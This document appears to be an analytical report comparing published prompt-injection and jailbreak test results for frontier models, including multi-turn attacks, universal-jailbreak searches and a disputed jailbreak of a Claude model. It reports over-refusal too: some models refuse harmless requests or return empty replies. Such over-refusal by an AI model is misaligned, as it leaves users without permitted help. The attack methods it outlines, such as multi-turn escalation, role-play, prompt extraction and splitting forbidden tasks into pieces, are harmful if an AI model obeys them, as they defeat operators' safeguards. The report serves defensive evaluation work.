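Anthropic's results for agents that browse the web or operate a computer changed sharply in spring 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a set of notes on Anthropic's published figures, compares this model with two from earlier in the year.

| Model | Computer use, single attempts | Browser, no safeguards | Browser, with safeguards |
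|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 17.8% | 80.4% | 7.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12.0% | 55.4% | 4.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 0.4% | 0.7% | 0% |

The browser rates are all consistent with a test of 148 scenarios. If that was the number, attacks succeeded in 119 scenarios against Opus 4.6 and in one against Mythos Preview when neither model had safeguards. Anthropic's safeguards cut the older model's count from 119 to 11, but Mythos Preview still did better without safeguards than Opus 4.6 did with them.

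An earlier version of this browser test seems to have been much easier. In that version, attacks on Opus 4.5 without safeguards or written reasoning succeeded in only 16.2% of scenarios. Opus 4.6 may have been worse than Opus 4.5 at resisting attacks while browsing, but a harder test is the more likely explanation, because Opus 4.6 was better at resisting attacks on the graphical interface.

Without extended reasoning, the computer-use rates in the notes were 20.0% for Opus 4.6 and 14.4% for Sonnet 4.6, both slightly above the rates in the table. The rate for Mythos Preview was 0.39%, slightly below its 0.43% with extended reasoning. Like the results for Kimi K2, these figures suggest that extra reasoning helps weaker models a little. It can't explain a fortyfold difference between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, so most of that improvement must have come from something else, such as training.

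The Decoder reported that the browser attack rate reached zero across 129 scenarios with Opus 5 in July. By the rule of three, zero failures in 129 independent trials would still be consistent with a true rate of up to 2.3%. That bound applies only to pages and attackers like those in the test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly warns that an absence of observed failures in the company's own alignment tests doesn't establish reliability across settings.

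Anthropic reports that Fable 5.1 resisted prompt injection at least as well as Fable 5 in all four test environments: coding, tool use, graphical interfaces and browsers. Anthropic's products also check tool results for injected instructions and block dangerous actions. A business that pays only for access to the model may not have these safeguards.

### What the companies disclose

OpenAI usually presents its results as robustness, the share of attacks that fail. Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, reports that on October 7 OpenAI published robustness scores for GPT-6 Sol of 99.99% against direct injections and 97.13% against indirect ones. This means that about one direct attack in 10,000 and about one indirect attack in 35 succeeded.

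TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives the equivalent figures for GPT-5.6, from August. GPT-5.6 Sol failed against about 0.05% of direct attacks written by GPT-Red, an attacker model that OpenAI trained. Indirect attacks succeeded 3.77% of the time. If OpenAI used the same tests both times, the direct rate fell by four-fifths between the two Sol models, while the indirect rate fell by a quarter. A likely reason is that a model can reject most direct attacks by ranking the operator's instructions above the user's, but an agent has to act on some of what it reads in a web page or a tool's reply.

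OpenAI's and Gray Swan's results also differ on which GPT-5.6 model is safest. In OpenAI's tests of indirect prompt injection, Sol had the highest attack success rate of the three variants, above Terra at 3.32% and Luna at 2.94%. On Gray Swan's benchmark, Sol was the most robust of the GPT-5.6 models. The differences in OpenAI's results are under one percentage point, so the disagreement may reflect only a small difference in the mix of attacks. An operator who chose Luna based on OpenAI's results might still have chosen a model that is easier to attack than Sol.

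These are average rates for single attempts in OpenAI's test environments, and TechRepublic notes that they don't measure the probability of a breach in real use. They also don't show how quickly the risk grows when an attacker keeps trying. Still, OpenAI now discloses more than VentureBeat found it had disclosed for GPT-5.2 in early 2026.

Google has described its methods in more detail than its results. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), a Google DeepMind report, explains that the company continuously runs adaptive attacks against past, current and future versions of Gemini. The Gemini 4 figures in this section, however, come from PromptArmor and are the best on its leaderboard, whereas Gemini 2.5 Pro finished last in Gray Swan's competition. Gemini 4's results may be partly due to a safeguard rather than the model. Future AGI's *Breaking Gemini (Defender's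 View)*, a vendor's article, mentions that Gemini 4 Argon, available to developers since October 13, adds real-time screening.

Anthropic still breaks its results down further than the others, and it lets Gray Swan run the external benchmark. But it is reporting on its own models, and it decides which tests to include in its system cards and how prominently to present them. Its lead was clearest on a benchmark that its staff helped to create. In PromptArmor's test, which Anthropic didn't design, Opus 5 and Fable 5.2 were behind both Gemini 4 models, although ahead of most of the other models tested. Google and OpenAI had released new models since July, so their rankings may reflect progress as much as a different choice of attacks. Only a test of all the current models on the same new attacks could separate these two explanations.

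## How well frontier models resist jailbreaks in conversation

Most injection tests give the attacker one piece of planted text, but a user who wants a forbidden answer can keep arguing with the chat agent. A jailbreak score based on single messages may be a poor guide to how a model behaves in conversation. In May 2026 Cisco, which sells safeguards for AI systems, compared single-message and multi-turn attacks on 15 closed models, whose developers keep the weights private. *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026) reports that each model received 2,006 single prompts and about 466 multi-turn attacks, without operator instructions or outside filters. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have since released newer models.

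The table shows the share of prompts or attacks that succeeded against nine of the models. The margins come from applying the study's formula for 95% intervals, ±1.96·√(p(1 − p)/n), to its sample sizes, assuming each model faced an equal share of the attacks.

| Model | Single prompts | Multi-turn attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.2% ± 0.6 | 11.2% ± 2.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% ± 0.7 | 24.7% ± 3.9 |
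| GPT-5.2 | 4.7% ± 0.9 | 23.5% ± 3.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% ± 1.7 | 73.4% ± 4.0 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 24.0% ± 1.9 | 43.5% ± 4.5 |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.1% ± 2.1 | 7.9% ± 2.4 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.2% ± 2.1 | 88.3% ± 2.9 |
| Nova Lite | 63.6% ± 2.1 | 28.9% ± 4.1 |
| Nova Micro | 64.9% ± 2.1 | 30.9% ± 4.2 |

The ranking changed a lot between the single-prompt and conversation tests. GPT-5.4 was among the best models on single prompts but came tenth in conversation, while Amazon's Nova 2 Lite rose from twelfth to first. A company choosing between the two by single-prompt score would have picked GPT-5.4, which failed three times as often as Nova 2 Lite in conversation. GPT-5.4 also did worse in conversation than its smaller versions, Mini (12.2%) and Nano (12.6%).

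Smaller differences between models mean little. Six models had multi-turn rates between 11.2% and 13.5%, which are too close to rank. The margins of error for Claude Opus 4.6, at 16.2%, and Opus 4.5, which had a lower rate, overlap. These margins are probably too narrow, because the formula treats every attack as independent, but each conversation contained about five attacks.

### Did the conversation cause the difference?

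Conley and Chang conclude that a single-turn score can't substitute for a multi-turn one, and the reordering supports their conclusion. It is harder to tell whether conversation itself weakened the models, because they paired the tests by model rather than by request, so the prompts differed in more than the number of turns.

Repetition is one possible cause of the higher multi-turn rates. GPT-5.4 failed on 2.7% of single prompts. If every try were independent, at least one of ten would succeed about 24% of the time, which is almost exactly the model's multi-turn rate. On the same assumption, Opus 4.5 would reach its multi-turn rate in only five or six tries, and Gemini 3 Pro in about seven. Repetition could therefore account for the whole increase in these models, although the study doesn't show that it did.

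Repetition can't explain why the three Nova models did better in conversation, since extra chances never hurt an attacker. One possible reason is that Cisco deliberately included many single prompts with high success rates, and the Nova models may have been especially vulnerable to those. Another is that persistence made the models more cautious, as it seems to have done with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in Sheoran and Hao's medical test. Nova 2 Lite may also refuse a lot, but Conley and Chang don't report how often the models turned down harmless requests. They also took the success labels from Cisco's testing without rechecking them.

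In Cisco's tests, switching on written reasoning cut the multi-turn failure rate of xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast from 88.3% to 43.5%. Even with reasoning, Grok failed far more often than any Claude or GPT model in the study. In the injection tests of Kimi K2 and Opus 4.6, reasoning changed the rate by only a few percentage points, so Grok's result may not carry over to other models. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* notes that no public benchmark or model card the researchers reviewed shows this kind of effect from switching reasoning on or off. An operator who turned Grok's reasoning off to save money could therefore have doubled its failure rate without knowing.

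The choice of model mattered much more than the attacker's strategy. Across all 15 models, success rates ranged from 20.0% for Crescendo-style gradual escalation to 29.9% for role-play. Within each of the five strategies Conley and Chang analysed, success rates against the most and least vulnerable models differed by at least 79 percentage points. Results by topic are much less reliable, because most topics had only about five attacks per model. Some topics also aren't jailbreaks by the definitions used here. For example, attempts to extract a hidden prompt, which succeeded 41.3% of the time across the models, are direct prompt injections.

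Cisco had done a similar study in 2025 on eight open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. According to Help Net Security, multi-turn attacks on those models succeeded two to ten times as often as single prompts, and more than 90% of the time against Mistral Large-2. Cisco sells guardrails, so it has a commercial interest in showing that models need extra protection, but Cisco's Chang told Help Net Security that guardrails "attenuate risk but do not eliminate it".

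### Universal jailbreaks and the effort of finding them

Cisco's rates count each forbidden answer separately, but someone planning a serious attack would need many answers, often on different parts of a problem. They would want a universal jailbreak, a technique that works across a wide range of forbidden requests to a given model. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models in partnership with their developers, works to find universal jailbreaks before criminals do. Its testers also check the quality of the answers, because a jailbreak is of little use if it makes the model ramble. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, AISI reports finding a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested. The jailbroken models' answers were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards.

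If experts can break every system, their success rate can't be used to tell a well-defended system from a poor one, so the institute also measures how long they need. Its experts searched two leading systems, released six months apart, for universal jailbreaks that would produce help with biological misuse. They broke the first in ten minutes because a publicly known attack still worked. The second took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, and required a new attack. The added time matters because most attackers have limited time and skill. The institute expects that a novice would need far longer than seven hours, and repeated failed attempts give the developer a chance to notice and ban the account.

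Xander Davies, in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the institute's work, calls time "a pretty rough metric". It depends on who is attacking and what they already know, and a single search gives no margin of error. Davies also points out that attackers' methods keep improving. If the institute's team got better during those six months, the defences improved by more than the 40-fold figure suggests, but the seven hours could also shrink as methods improve further. Only the first attacker has to spend the seven hours. Once a working attack is published, others can copy it until the developer blocks it, which is how the first system was broken in ten minutes.

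Progress has also been uneven across types of request and across companies. On one model, Davies's team needed about five hours to get forbidden help with biology and about ten minutes for other harmful requests. Among the latest models from different companies, the time ranged from about 30 minutes to about five hours. Davies attributes the gains mainly to companies' work on defences. Some of these defences are filters around the model, so the times apply to whole systems. A shop worried about its assistant writing abuse would gain little from a developer's work to block help with biological weapons.

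In 2026, testers could still break cyber safeguards within hours. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that the institute took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5. It worked on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI supplied, including in multi-turn agent tasks. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but the institute couldn't verify how well the final version worked. The security vendor Penligent, citing OpenAI's system card, reports that the institute found universal cyber jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 in every round of testing before launch, some within hours. OpenAI blocked those attacks, and the institute expected further testing to find similar ones. The seven-hour figure was for biology, so these cyber results don't show that progress has stopped.

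### What the companies report about newer models

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, refused 91.5% of requests in the company's cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The 95% intervals do not overlap (88.4% to 94.4% for Astra and 53.9% to 64.1% for Sol). The system card gives refusal rates for other kinds of request and for two cheaper GPT-6 models. All the tests ran without the external safeguards that OpenAI uses in its products.

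| Forbidden request | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, high risk | 5.8% | 97.3% | 85.8% | 73.8% |
| Biology, severe | 10.3% | 98.2% | 81.3% | 73.0% |
| Violence, moderate | 21.6% | 94.7% | 89.5% | 77.0% |
| Violence, severe | 48.3% | 98.3% | 90.5% | 89.3% |
| Cyberattacks | 59.0% | 91.5% | 79.8% | 87.5% |

The comparison puts GPT-5.6 Sol at a disadvantage because attacker models wrote the prompts to break earlier GPT models, and the prompts were chosen because they worked on these predecessors of Astra. The list of prompts is also fixed. OpenAI had half of them written by an attacker that hadn't produced any of the training data, so Astra's score can't come only from practice against the same attacker.

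OpenAI also ran an adaptive multi-turn test, using attackers not used in Astra's training. A model passed only if it gave no unsafe help in any allowed attempt. OpenAI reports that all three GPT-6 models improved on their predecessors, and that Astra and GPT-6 Sol are its most robust models in both the static and the multi-turn tests. It adds that some of Luna's high scores may reflect a tendency to refuse too often. That might explain why Luna beat the more capable GPT-6 Sol on cyberattacks.

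Astra also refuses slightly more harmless biology questions than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, even though OpenAI found fewer unnecessary refusals overall. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, tested both models with safeguards on. Astra refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for Sol, but it allowed only 95.3% of harmless requests, down from 99%.

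One part of the automated testing in OpenAI's search for universal jailbreaks used an estimated 200,000 GPU-hours, equivalent to running one chip for almost 23 years. That figure counts only the computing used by the model under attack. Much of the testing gave attackers access to Astra's private reasoning and OpenAI's safeguard policies, which outsiders can't see. The search found new jailbreaks that produced help with software exploits, and OpenAI added protections against them. Four private testing firms, which could see where the safeguards had blocked them, found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria. Those criteria consider both how much forbidden behaviour an attack unlocks and how much of its ability the model keeps.

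Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 reports that the share of safe responses in multi-turn conversations about biological weapons fell from 94% with Fable 5 to 73% with Fable 5.1 when testers used the programming interface. In Anthropic's own chat app, it fell only from 92% to 89%. The app's standing instructions may explain the difference, in which case a business that builds its own assistant on the programming interface wouldn't get that protection automatically. On cyberattacks, Fable 5.1 was about as safe as Fable 5, with 96% safe responses through the interface and 99% in the app.

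Attacks on the safeguards around Fable 5.1 mostly failed. In one automated test, an attacker could make 400 calls and rewind the conversation to try a different branch. It succeeded 4.5% of the time, compared with 4.6% against Fable 5. Trajectory Labs, an outside testing company, sent the model more than 6,500 requests over 74 hours of testing without finding a universal jailbreak. Its most promising attempts split a forbidden task into permitted pieces, but less capable models could also have supplied those pieces.

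### The jailbreak of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has much stronger safeguards against cyberattacks. Only a small group of approved organisations could use Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company, the US government, the UK institute and others spent thousands of hours testing before the launch, and none of them had found a universal jailbreak. Anthropic still expected someone to find one eventually, and expected narrower jailbreaks to be found sooner.

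Within days, a well-known jailbreaker who goes by Pliny the Liberator announced a way past Claude Fable 5's safeguards and published what was supposedly its system prompt. VPN Central's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass* reports that the claim covered harmful material on cybersecurity and chemistry. Anthropic didn't confirm that the prompt was genuine and denied that the examples showed a real bypass. According to Daily Security Review's *Anthropic Disputes Jailbreak Claim Against Claude Fable 5*, the company's reason was that the technique had not got past its safety classifiers.

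The other claim had far larger consequences. Researchers at Amazon reported a method that got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. On June 12, after learning of the report, the US government barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

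Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) confirms that the Amazon method got past a safeguard but disputes that this was dangerous. When Anthropic gave the same tasks to weaker models, several found the same vulnerabilities, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7. Every model tested could produce the exploit demonstration, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had deliberately set Fable 5's classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, as a safety margin. By the company's account, the method got past only that margin and produced routine defensive work.

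Outside experts described the episode differently. Schneier (2026) wrote in *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* that the restriction on creating cyberattacks "was bypassed within days". Katie Moussouris, head of the security company Luta Security, read the report unpaid at Anthropic's request. In an Atlantic article quoted by Willison (2026), she called what happened "the model working as intended" for cyberdefence. Schneier is right that a safeguard failed, but the evidence favours Moussouris on how much harm the failure allowed, because an attacker could have got the same help from older models.

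Most of that evidence comes from Anthropic, which was eager to put its product back on sale. The comparison with weaker models also covers only what the Amazon researchers obtained, so it doesn't rule out that someone else could have used the method to get more. Anthropic reports that the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the safeguards from before and after the incident and found both extraordinarily strong.

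Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported method more than 99% of the time, with Opus 4.8 as the fallback, but it also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. The government lifted the restrictions on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic wrote at the time that nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak for it.

The company had objected that if one narrow jailbreak were enough reason to recall a model, no leading developer could release anything. It began drafting a common scale of jailbreak severity with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The proposed scale has four criteria: how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many different harmful tasks it works on, how little effort it takes to turn into an attack, and how easily others could obtain it. The Amazon method would score low on the first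 criterion because weaker models could do the same things. A universal jailbreak of Fable 5 that preserved the model's full abilities would score high on the first two criteria, even if experts took weeks to find it.

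## The argument that stronger models are needed

An operator who has seen these test results might decide to buy the most capable model available. *Prompt injection*, a documentation page for OpenClaw, recommends "the latest-generation, best-tier model" for any agent that can run tools or reach files and networks. OpenClaw is software for running a personal AI agent that reads messages and can execute commands on its owner's computer. The page tells users not to use older, weaker or smaller models for agents that have tools or read untrusted inboxes, because the risk of prompt injection "is often too high". Smaller models are usually fine for an assistant that has no tools and receives messages only from people its owner trusts. That exception doesn't cover the shop's assistant, which issues refunds and answers strangers.

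OpenClaw bases the advice partly on Gray Swan's public competition, where the more capable Claude models were more robust, from Opus 4.5 down to Haiku 4.5. The page also cites the result for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which fits the advice badly because that model was also top-tier and came last.

"Latest-generation" and "best-tier" are also separate recommendations. A company with a fixed budget may have to choose between this year's cheap model and last year's expensive one.

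### The premises

OpenClaw gives advice rather than a full argument, but someone who thinks that operators need stronger models could defend the view like this:

1. A useful agent must read text from people its operator doesn't trust.
2. Telling an attack from a legitimate request takes an understanding of the context.
3. More capable models understand context better and therefore resist attacks better.
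4. Attackers also gain from more capable models, so an agent with a weak model becomes easier to attack over time.
5. Controls outside the model can't make up the difference.

The shop can't avoid untrusted text, because its support assistant has to read customers' messages to be useful. The assistant's need for context is also hard to dispute, since it should give a courier's tracking service the postcode it asks for but not a card number.

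Attackers seem to gain from stronger models. *Replicating TEMPEST at Scale* (Young, 2025) cites a study in which attacks succeeded more often the larger the attacking model was relative to its target (a correlation of 0.51, where 1 would be perfect). Attackers also don't need to get past the safeguards of a commercial model. Young ran the attacks with DeepSeek V3.1, which anyone can download. A shop that keeps the same model for years will therefore probably become easier to attack. That is a reason to upgrade, but upgrading won't necessarily put the shop ahead, because attackers can upgrade too.

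The claim about outside controls is the most disputed of the five, and OpenClaw itself doesn't accept it. Its page calls model choice the "first and cheapest layer" and tells users to keep permissions, approvals and other hard limits as well. ClawSouls' *The most exciting line was buried in a system card* quotes Anthropic's Boris Cherny calling Opus 5 "our least prompt injectable model yet". But Cherny credited the near-zero attack rates to the model and outside safeguards together.

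The remaining claim, that more capable models resist attacks better, is the one researchers have tested most. Khodayari and colleagues saw models point out a planted instruction and follow it anyway, so understanding an attack doesn't guarantee resisting it. *CoDeL* (2026), which studies injections that take effect only after a delay, conjectures that a larger model might notice sooner that a task had gone off course, but that it might also find a plausible attack more persuasive because it follows instructions better. Its experiments covered only small models, so they can't show which effect is stronger.

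### Where more capable models did better

The best evidence for the argument comes from models that one company released together, since their training was probably similar. OpenAI offers GPT-5.6 in three variants, of which Sol is the most capable, followed by Terra and Luna. Anthropic's system card for Opus 5 gives the three variants' results on Gray Swan's benchmark of indirect injections. An attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 20.0% of the time against Sol, 30.4% against Terra and 43.9% against Luna. This is the order to expect if more capable models resist injections better, and the gaps are large.

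However, three models would fall in this order by chance one time in six, and the same is true of the three Claude 4.5 models that OpenClaw cites. OpenAI's own tests narrowly put the GPT-5.6 variants in the reverse order. Gray Swan also tested other companies' models through their public interfaces, which may include safeguards, so its results don't necessarily describe the models alone.

New models have often resisted attacks much better than older ones from the same company. Anthropic compared Opus 5 with its predecessor, Opus 4.8, with written reasoning switched on and without outside safeguards. The share of attacks that succeeded fell from 7.03% to 0.56% in coding, from 7.14% to 0.54% on a graphical interface, and from 31.5% to 3.70% in a browser. When Anthropic released Sonnet 5, it also reported that the model was safer as an agent than Sonnet 4.6, especially in resisting prompt injection.

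These models also became more capable between generations, but Anthropic trains its models against injections too, so their robustness may not come from greater capability. Sometimes a new generation is little or no more robust than the last, as with GPT-5.6 Sol on Gray Swan's benchmark and Kimi K3.1 Pro on PromptArmor's.

### Weak correlations across companies

Across the 13 models in the competition, Dziemian and colleagues found that attacks tended to succeed less often against more capable models. They measured capability by GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions. But the correlation was weak (−0.31), and one at least this strong would appear about three times in ten even if capability and attack success were unrelated (p = 0.3). Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored about 85% on the test, yet attacks succeeded almost twice as often against Gemini.

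The competition included too few models to rule out a fairly strong link. A standard 95% interval for the correlation runs from about −0.7 to 0.3. The lack of a significant correlation is therefore only weak evidence that capability doesn't matter, but OpenClaw can't cite the competition as evidence that capability matters across companies.

Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *INFUSE*, got a similar result from a different kind of test. They gave 19 models 40 long jobs on a computer's command line, such as debugging or deploying software. They planted injections where an agent would come across them while working, including in file names, settings and the output of other programs. The average attack success rate ranged from 3.2% against the most robust model to 41.9% against the least robust. The correlation between attack success and scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad academic exam, was −0.28.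 Even if this correlation and the one from the competition are both real, capability would account for less than a tenth of the variation in attack success.

The number of steps an agent took was a better predictor of hijacking. Models that took more steps when not under attack were hijacked more often when attacked (a correlation of about 0.50), perhaps because they read more of the planted text. But within a single model, longer runs were no riskier than shorter ones, so the number of steps may just reflect some other difference between models.

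Comparisons like these could hide a benefit of capability, because a weak model may obey an attacker but fail at the task, which looks like resistance. *Readable Before Actionable* (2026) reduces this problem by comparing models that performed harmless tasks about equally well. Among the Qwen 2.5 models that got at least 90% of those tasks right, attack success rose to 47.0% for the 7-billion-parameter version, then fell slightly to 42.5% for the 14-billion-parameter version. It was 27.1% for Llama 3.1 8B, which comes from a different company. The 14-billion-parameter model ran in a compressed form, which may have affected its result, but the gap between companies was much larger than the gap between sizes.

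Size was also a poor predictor of resistance to jailbreaks. In December 2025 Young tested ten models on the same 100 harmful requests using TEMPEST, a published multi-turn attack that pursues several conversations in parallel and abandons the less promising ones. The table shows seven of the ten models, and its last column gives the total number of calls to the attacker, the target and the judge.

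| Model | Parameters | Requests on which the attack succeeded | Calls needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 12 billion | 100% | 1,392 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 21 billion | 78% | 24,456 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 117 billion | 73% | 24,301 |
| MiniMax M2 | 230 billion | 55% | 13,063 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 675 billion | 100% | 893 |
| Kimi K2 | 1 trillion | 97% | 4,170 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 1 trillion | 42% | 8,658 |

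Across all ten models, size was almost unrelated to attack success (rank correlation −0.12, p = 0.74). Larger models did not take more work to attack, either. Attacking GPT-OSS 20B took 27 times as many calls as attacking Mistral Large 3, which is 32 times as large.

Young's data don't fully support the conclusion that gains in capability don't bring gains in safety. Parameter count is a crude measure of capability, especially for the nine of the ten models that use only a small part of their parameters on each token. The attack succeeded on at least 96% of requests against six of the models, so the test could hardly distinguish between them. DeepSeek V3.1 was the attacker, the main judge and one of the targets, and a second judge agreed with it in only 78.8% of a sample of conversations. The study included no flagship model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

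### A cheaper model that resisted better

Anthropic's tests of its own models are harder to reconcile with the argument, because one company trained all of them. Sonnet 5 is less capable and cheaper than Opus 5, and the Fable models are in the most expensive tier. The table shows the share of attack attempts that succeeded in the tests Anthropic published in September. The models were tested with written reasoning on and without the probes that Anthropic's products use to check incoming text for injections.

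| Model | Coding, older attacker | Coding, newer attacker | Graphical interface | Browser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 56.87% | 0.07% | 2.64% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.70% | 86.87% | 2.50% | 6.04% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% | 90.93% | 0.18% | 2.09% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 19.47% | 2.25% | 0.28% |

Both coding attackers are versions of Gray Swan's Shade, and both had 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios. Gray Swan trained the newer version for longer and on more varied attacks. The newer version succeeded in 19.47% of attempts against Sonnet 5 and 90.93% against the more capable Opus 5. Sonnet 5's lower rate can't be due to a later release, because Anthropic released it before Opus 5.

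Sonnet 5 had the lowest attack success rate in three of the four tests, but on the graphical interface attacks succeeded more than ten times as often against it as against Opus 5. With repeated attempts, the newer coding attacker succeeded against Sonnet 5 at least once in 36 of the 40 scenarios. Anthropic regards that attacker as a stress test rather than a realistic threat, because Gray Swan trained it on the scenarios it later attacked.

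### How the fallback distorts the comparison

The Fable and Opus 5 results also reflect Opus 4.8, which handled the requests that Anthropic's cyber classifier flagged. With the older coding attacker, this fallback happened for 99% of requests to Fable 5, 95% to Fable 5.1, 57% to Opus 5 and none to Sonnet 5.

With the newer attacker, the older Opus 4.8 answered about 64% of the requests sent to Fable 5.1. Fable 5.1 answered the other 2,826 itself, and none of those attacks succeeded. Since 56.87% of all attempts succeeded, attacks must have worked on nearly 90% of the requests that Opus 4.8 answered. The stronger model appears to have resisted the attacks far better.

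But the comparison isn't fair, because the classifier determined which model faced which attacks. Suppose some attacks would fool any model and the rest would fool none, and the classifier flags exactly the ones that would work because they look most like hacking. Fable 5.1 would then have a perfect record on the remaining attacks, even if it were no more robust than Opus 4.8. The classifier seems to have responded to the attacks themselves, since it diverted 95% of Fable 5.1's requests for one attacker and 64% for the other, though both worked on the same 40 scenarios.

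The attacks were probably also better suited to attacking the older model. Gray Swan trained its attacker against earlier Claude models and then ran it unchanged against the latest ones, including Fable 5.1. A real attacker could keep adapting until something worked. To compare the two models properly, testers would have to run the full set of attacks against both with the classifier off and train an attacker against each, but Anthropic now requires outside testers to leave its classifiers on.

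Selection probably doesn't explain everything, however. Classifiers also screened requests to Fable 5 and Opus 5, and the newer attacker still hijacked both models directly. Screening therefore didn't guarantee a perfect record, so Fable 5.1 is probably more robust against these attacks than Fable 5. But in the browser test, eight of the 29 successful attacks on Fable 5.1 didn't involve a fallback. Those eight were a little under 1% of the attempts it handled alone, whereas about one in six of the attempts that fell back to Opus 4.8 succeeded.

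The older coding attacker allows a cleaner comparison because Anthropic had also run it in July, with no fallback and with the same attacks against every model. It succeeded in 7.03% of attempts against Opus 4.8 and 0.45% against Mythos 5, which is the same underlying model as Fable 5. In September, its success rate against Fable 5 was 9.70%, about 20 times the rate for Mythos 5, almost certainly because the fallback, a safeguard against cyberattacks, had Opus 4.8 answering for Fable 5.

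The July results partly support the argument, because Mythos 5 clearly beat the older and less capable Opus 4.8. But Sonnet 5 (0.31%) and Opus 5 (0.56%) did about as well as Mythos 5. In the browser test, also without fallback, 29.7% of attempts against Mythos 5 succeeded, which was nearly as high as the rate for Opus 4.8 and 32 times the rate for Sonnet 5. Anthropic had acknowledged in June that Mythos 5 was broadly comparable to Opus 4.8 at resisting attacks on agents, despite its record score on Gray Swan's benchmark.

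Outside testers of Fable 5 also had trouble with the fallback. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Anthropic's coding agent recorded the switch to Opus 4.8 only in a separate log, and that a flagged API request got no answer unless the tester had enabled the fallback. Reco, a security vendor, gave Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 nearly identical safety scores, but Fable 5 returned an empty reply 61% of the time, compared with 1% for Opus 4.8. An empty reply stops an attack, but it doesn't show the understanding of context that the argument attributes to stronger models, and it would be useless to the shop's customers.

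### Price, newness, training and reasoning

Price tier is a poor guide to robustness. Mowshowitz notes in *Claude Opus 5* that Opus 5 came out at half the price of Fable 5. Yet it did slightly better on Gray Swan's benchmark in July and again in September, when the attack success rates within 15 attempts were 4.8% for Opus 5 and 6.5% for Fable 5. The best model from any other company in September was Gemini 3.7 Flash, from Google's cheaper line, at 9.2%. Most of the others were between 24% and 53%. In November, Anthropic released Fable 5.2 at a lower price than Fable 5.1, so a higher price doesn't mean a stronger model even within one line of models.

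Newness is a better guide to robustness. In the competition, Amazon's cheap Nova 2 Lite was more capable and more robust than the older, expensive Nova 1 Premier. Anthropic's small Haiku 5.5 also resists attacks fairly well. *AutoPI* (2026) reports that a fixed set of attacks succeeded against it in 4.1% of scenarios, compared with 10.4% for Qwen3.6-35B, an open model.

Replacing a model can stop some known attacks from working, even if the new model is no more intelligent. A reader of Schneier on Security pointed out that a model's weights stay fixed after release, so an attack that works will keep working until the developer changes them. Replacement doesn't always help much, though. Anthropic developed the attacks in its September browser test against Opus 4.7, and some still succeeded against every newer model in the table.

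The evidence indicates that resistance to attacks comes mostly from training against them. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that robustness depends more on a model's family and training recipe than on raw capability. *AutoPI* says the same, citing earlier work. The uneven results among Anthropic's models also support this explanation. Sonnet 5 had the best result in the browser test but nearly the worst in the graphical interface test. Training on particular kinds of attack would produce this pattern, whereas if resistance came mainly from general understanding, it should carry over from one interface to the other. The most direct evidence comes from OpenAI's *IH-Challenge* experiment, in which extra training on the same model cut human attackers' success by two-thirds.

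Capability may still matter indirectly, because a model that understands more might learn more from the same training. None of these studies tested this by giving a weak model and a strong one identical training against attacks. The comparison between GPT-5.6 variants is the closest to such a test, but OpenAI hasn't shown that their training was the same.

Written reasoning is easier to study because testers can often switch it on and off in the same model. The table gives the share of attack attempts that succeeded, except for Kimi K2, where it gives the share of harmful requests on which a multi-turn attack succeeded.

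| Model and test | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2, jailbreaks | 97% | 42% |
| Opus 4.8, coding, older attacker | 17.44% | 7.03% |
| Sonnet 5, coding, newer attacker | 40.30% | 19.47% |
| Opus 5, coding, newer attacker | 84.94% | 90.93% |
| Sonnet 5, graphical interface | 4.86% | 2.25% |
| Opus 5, graphical interface | 3.57% | 0.18% |
| Opus 4.8, browser | 17.8% | 31.5% |

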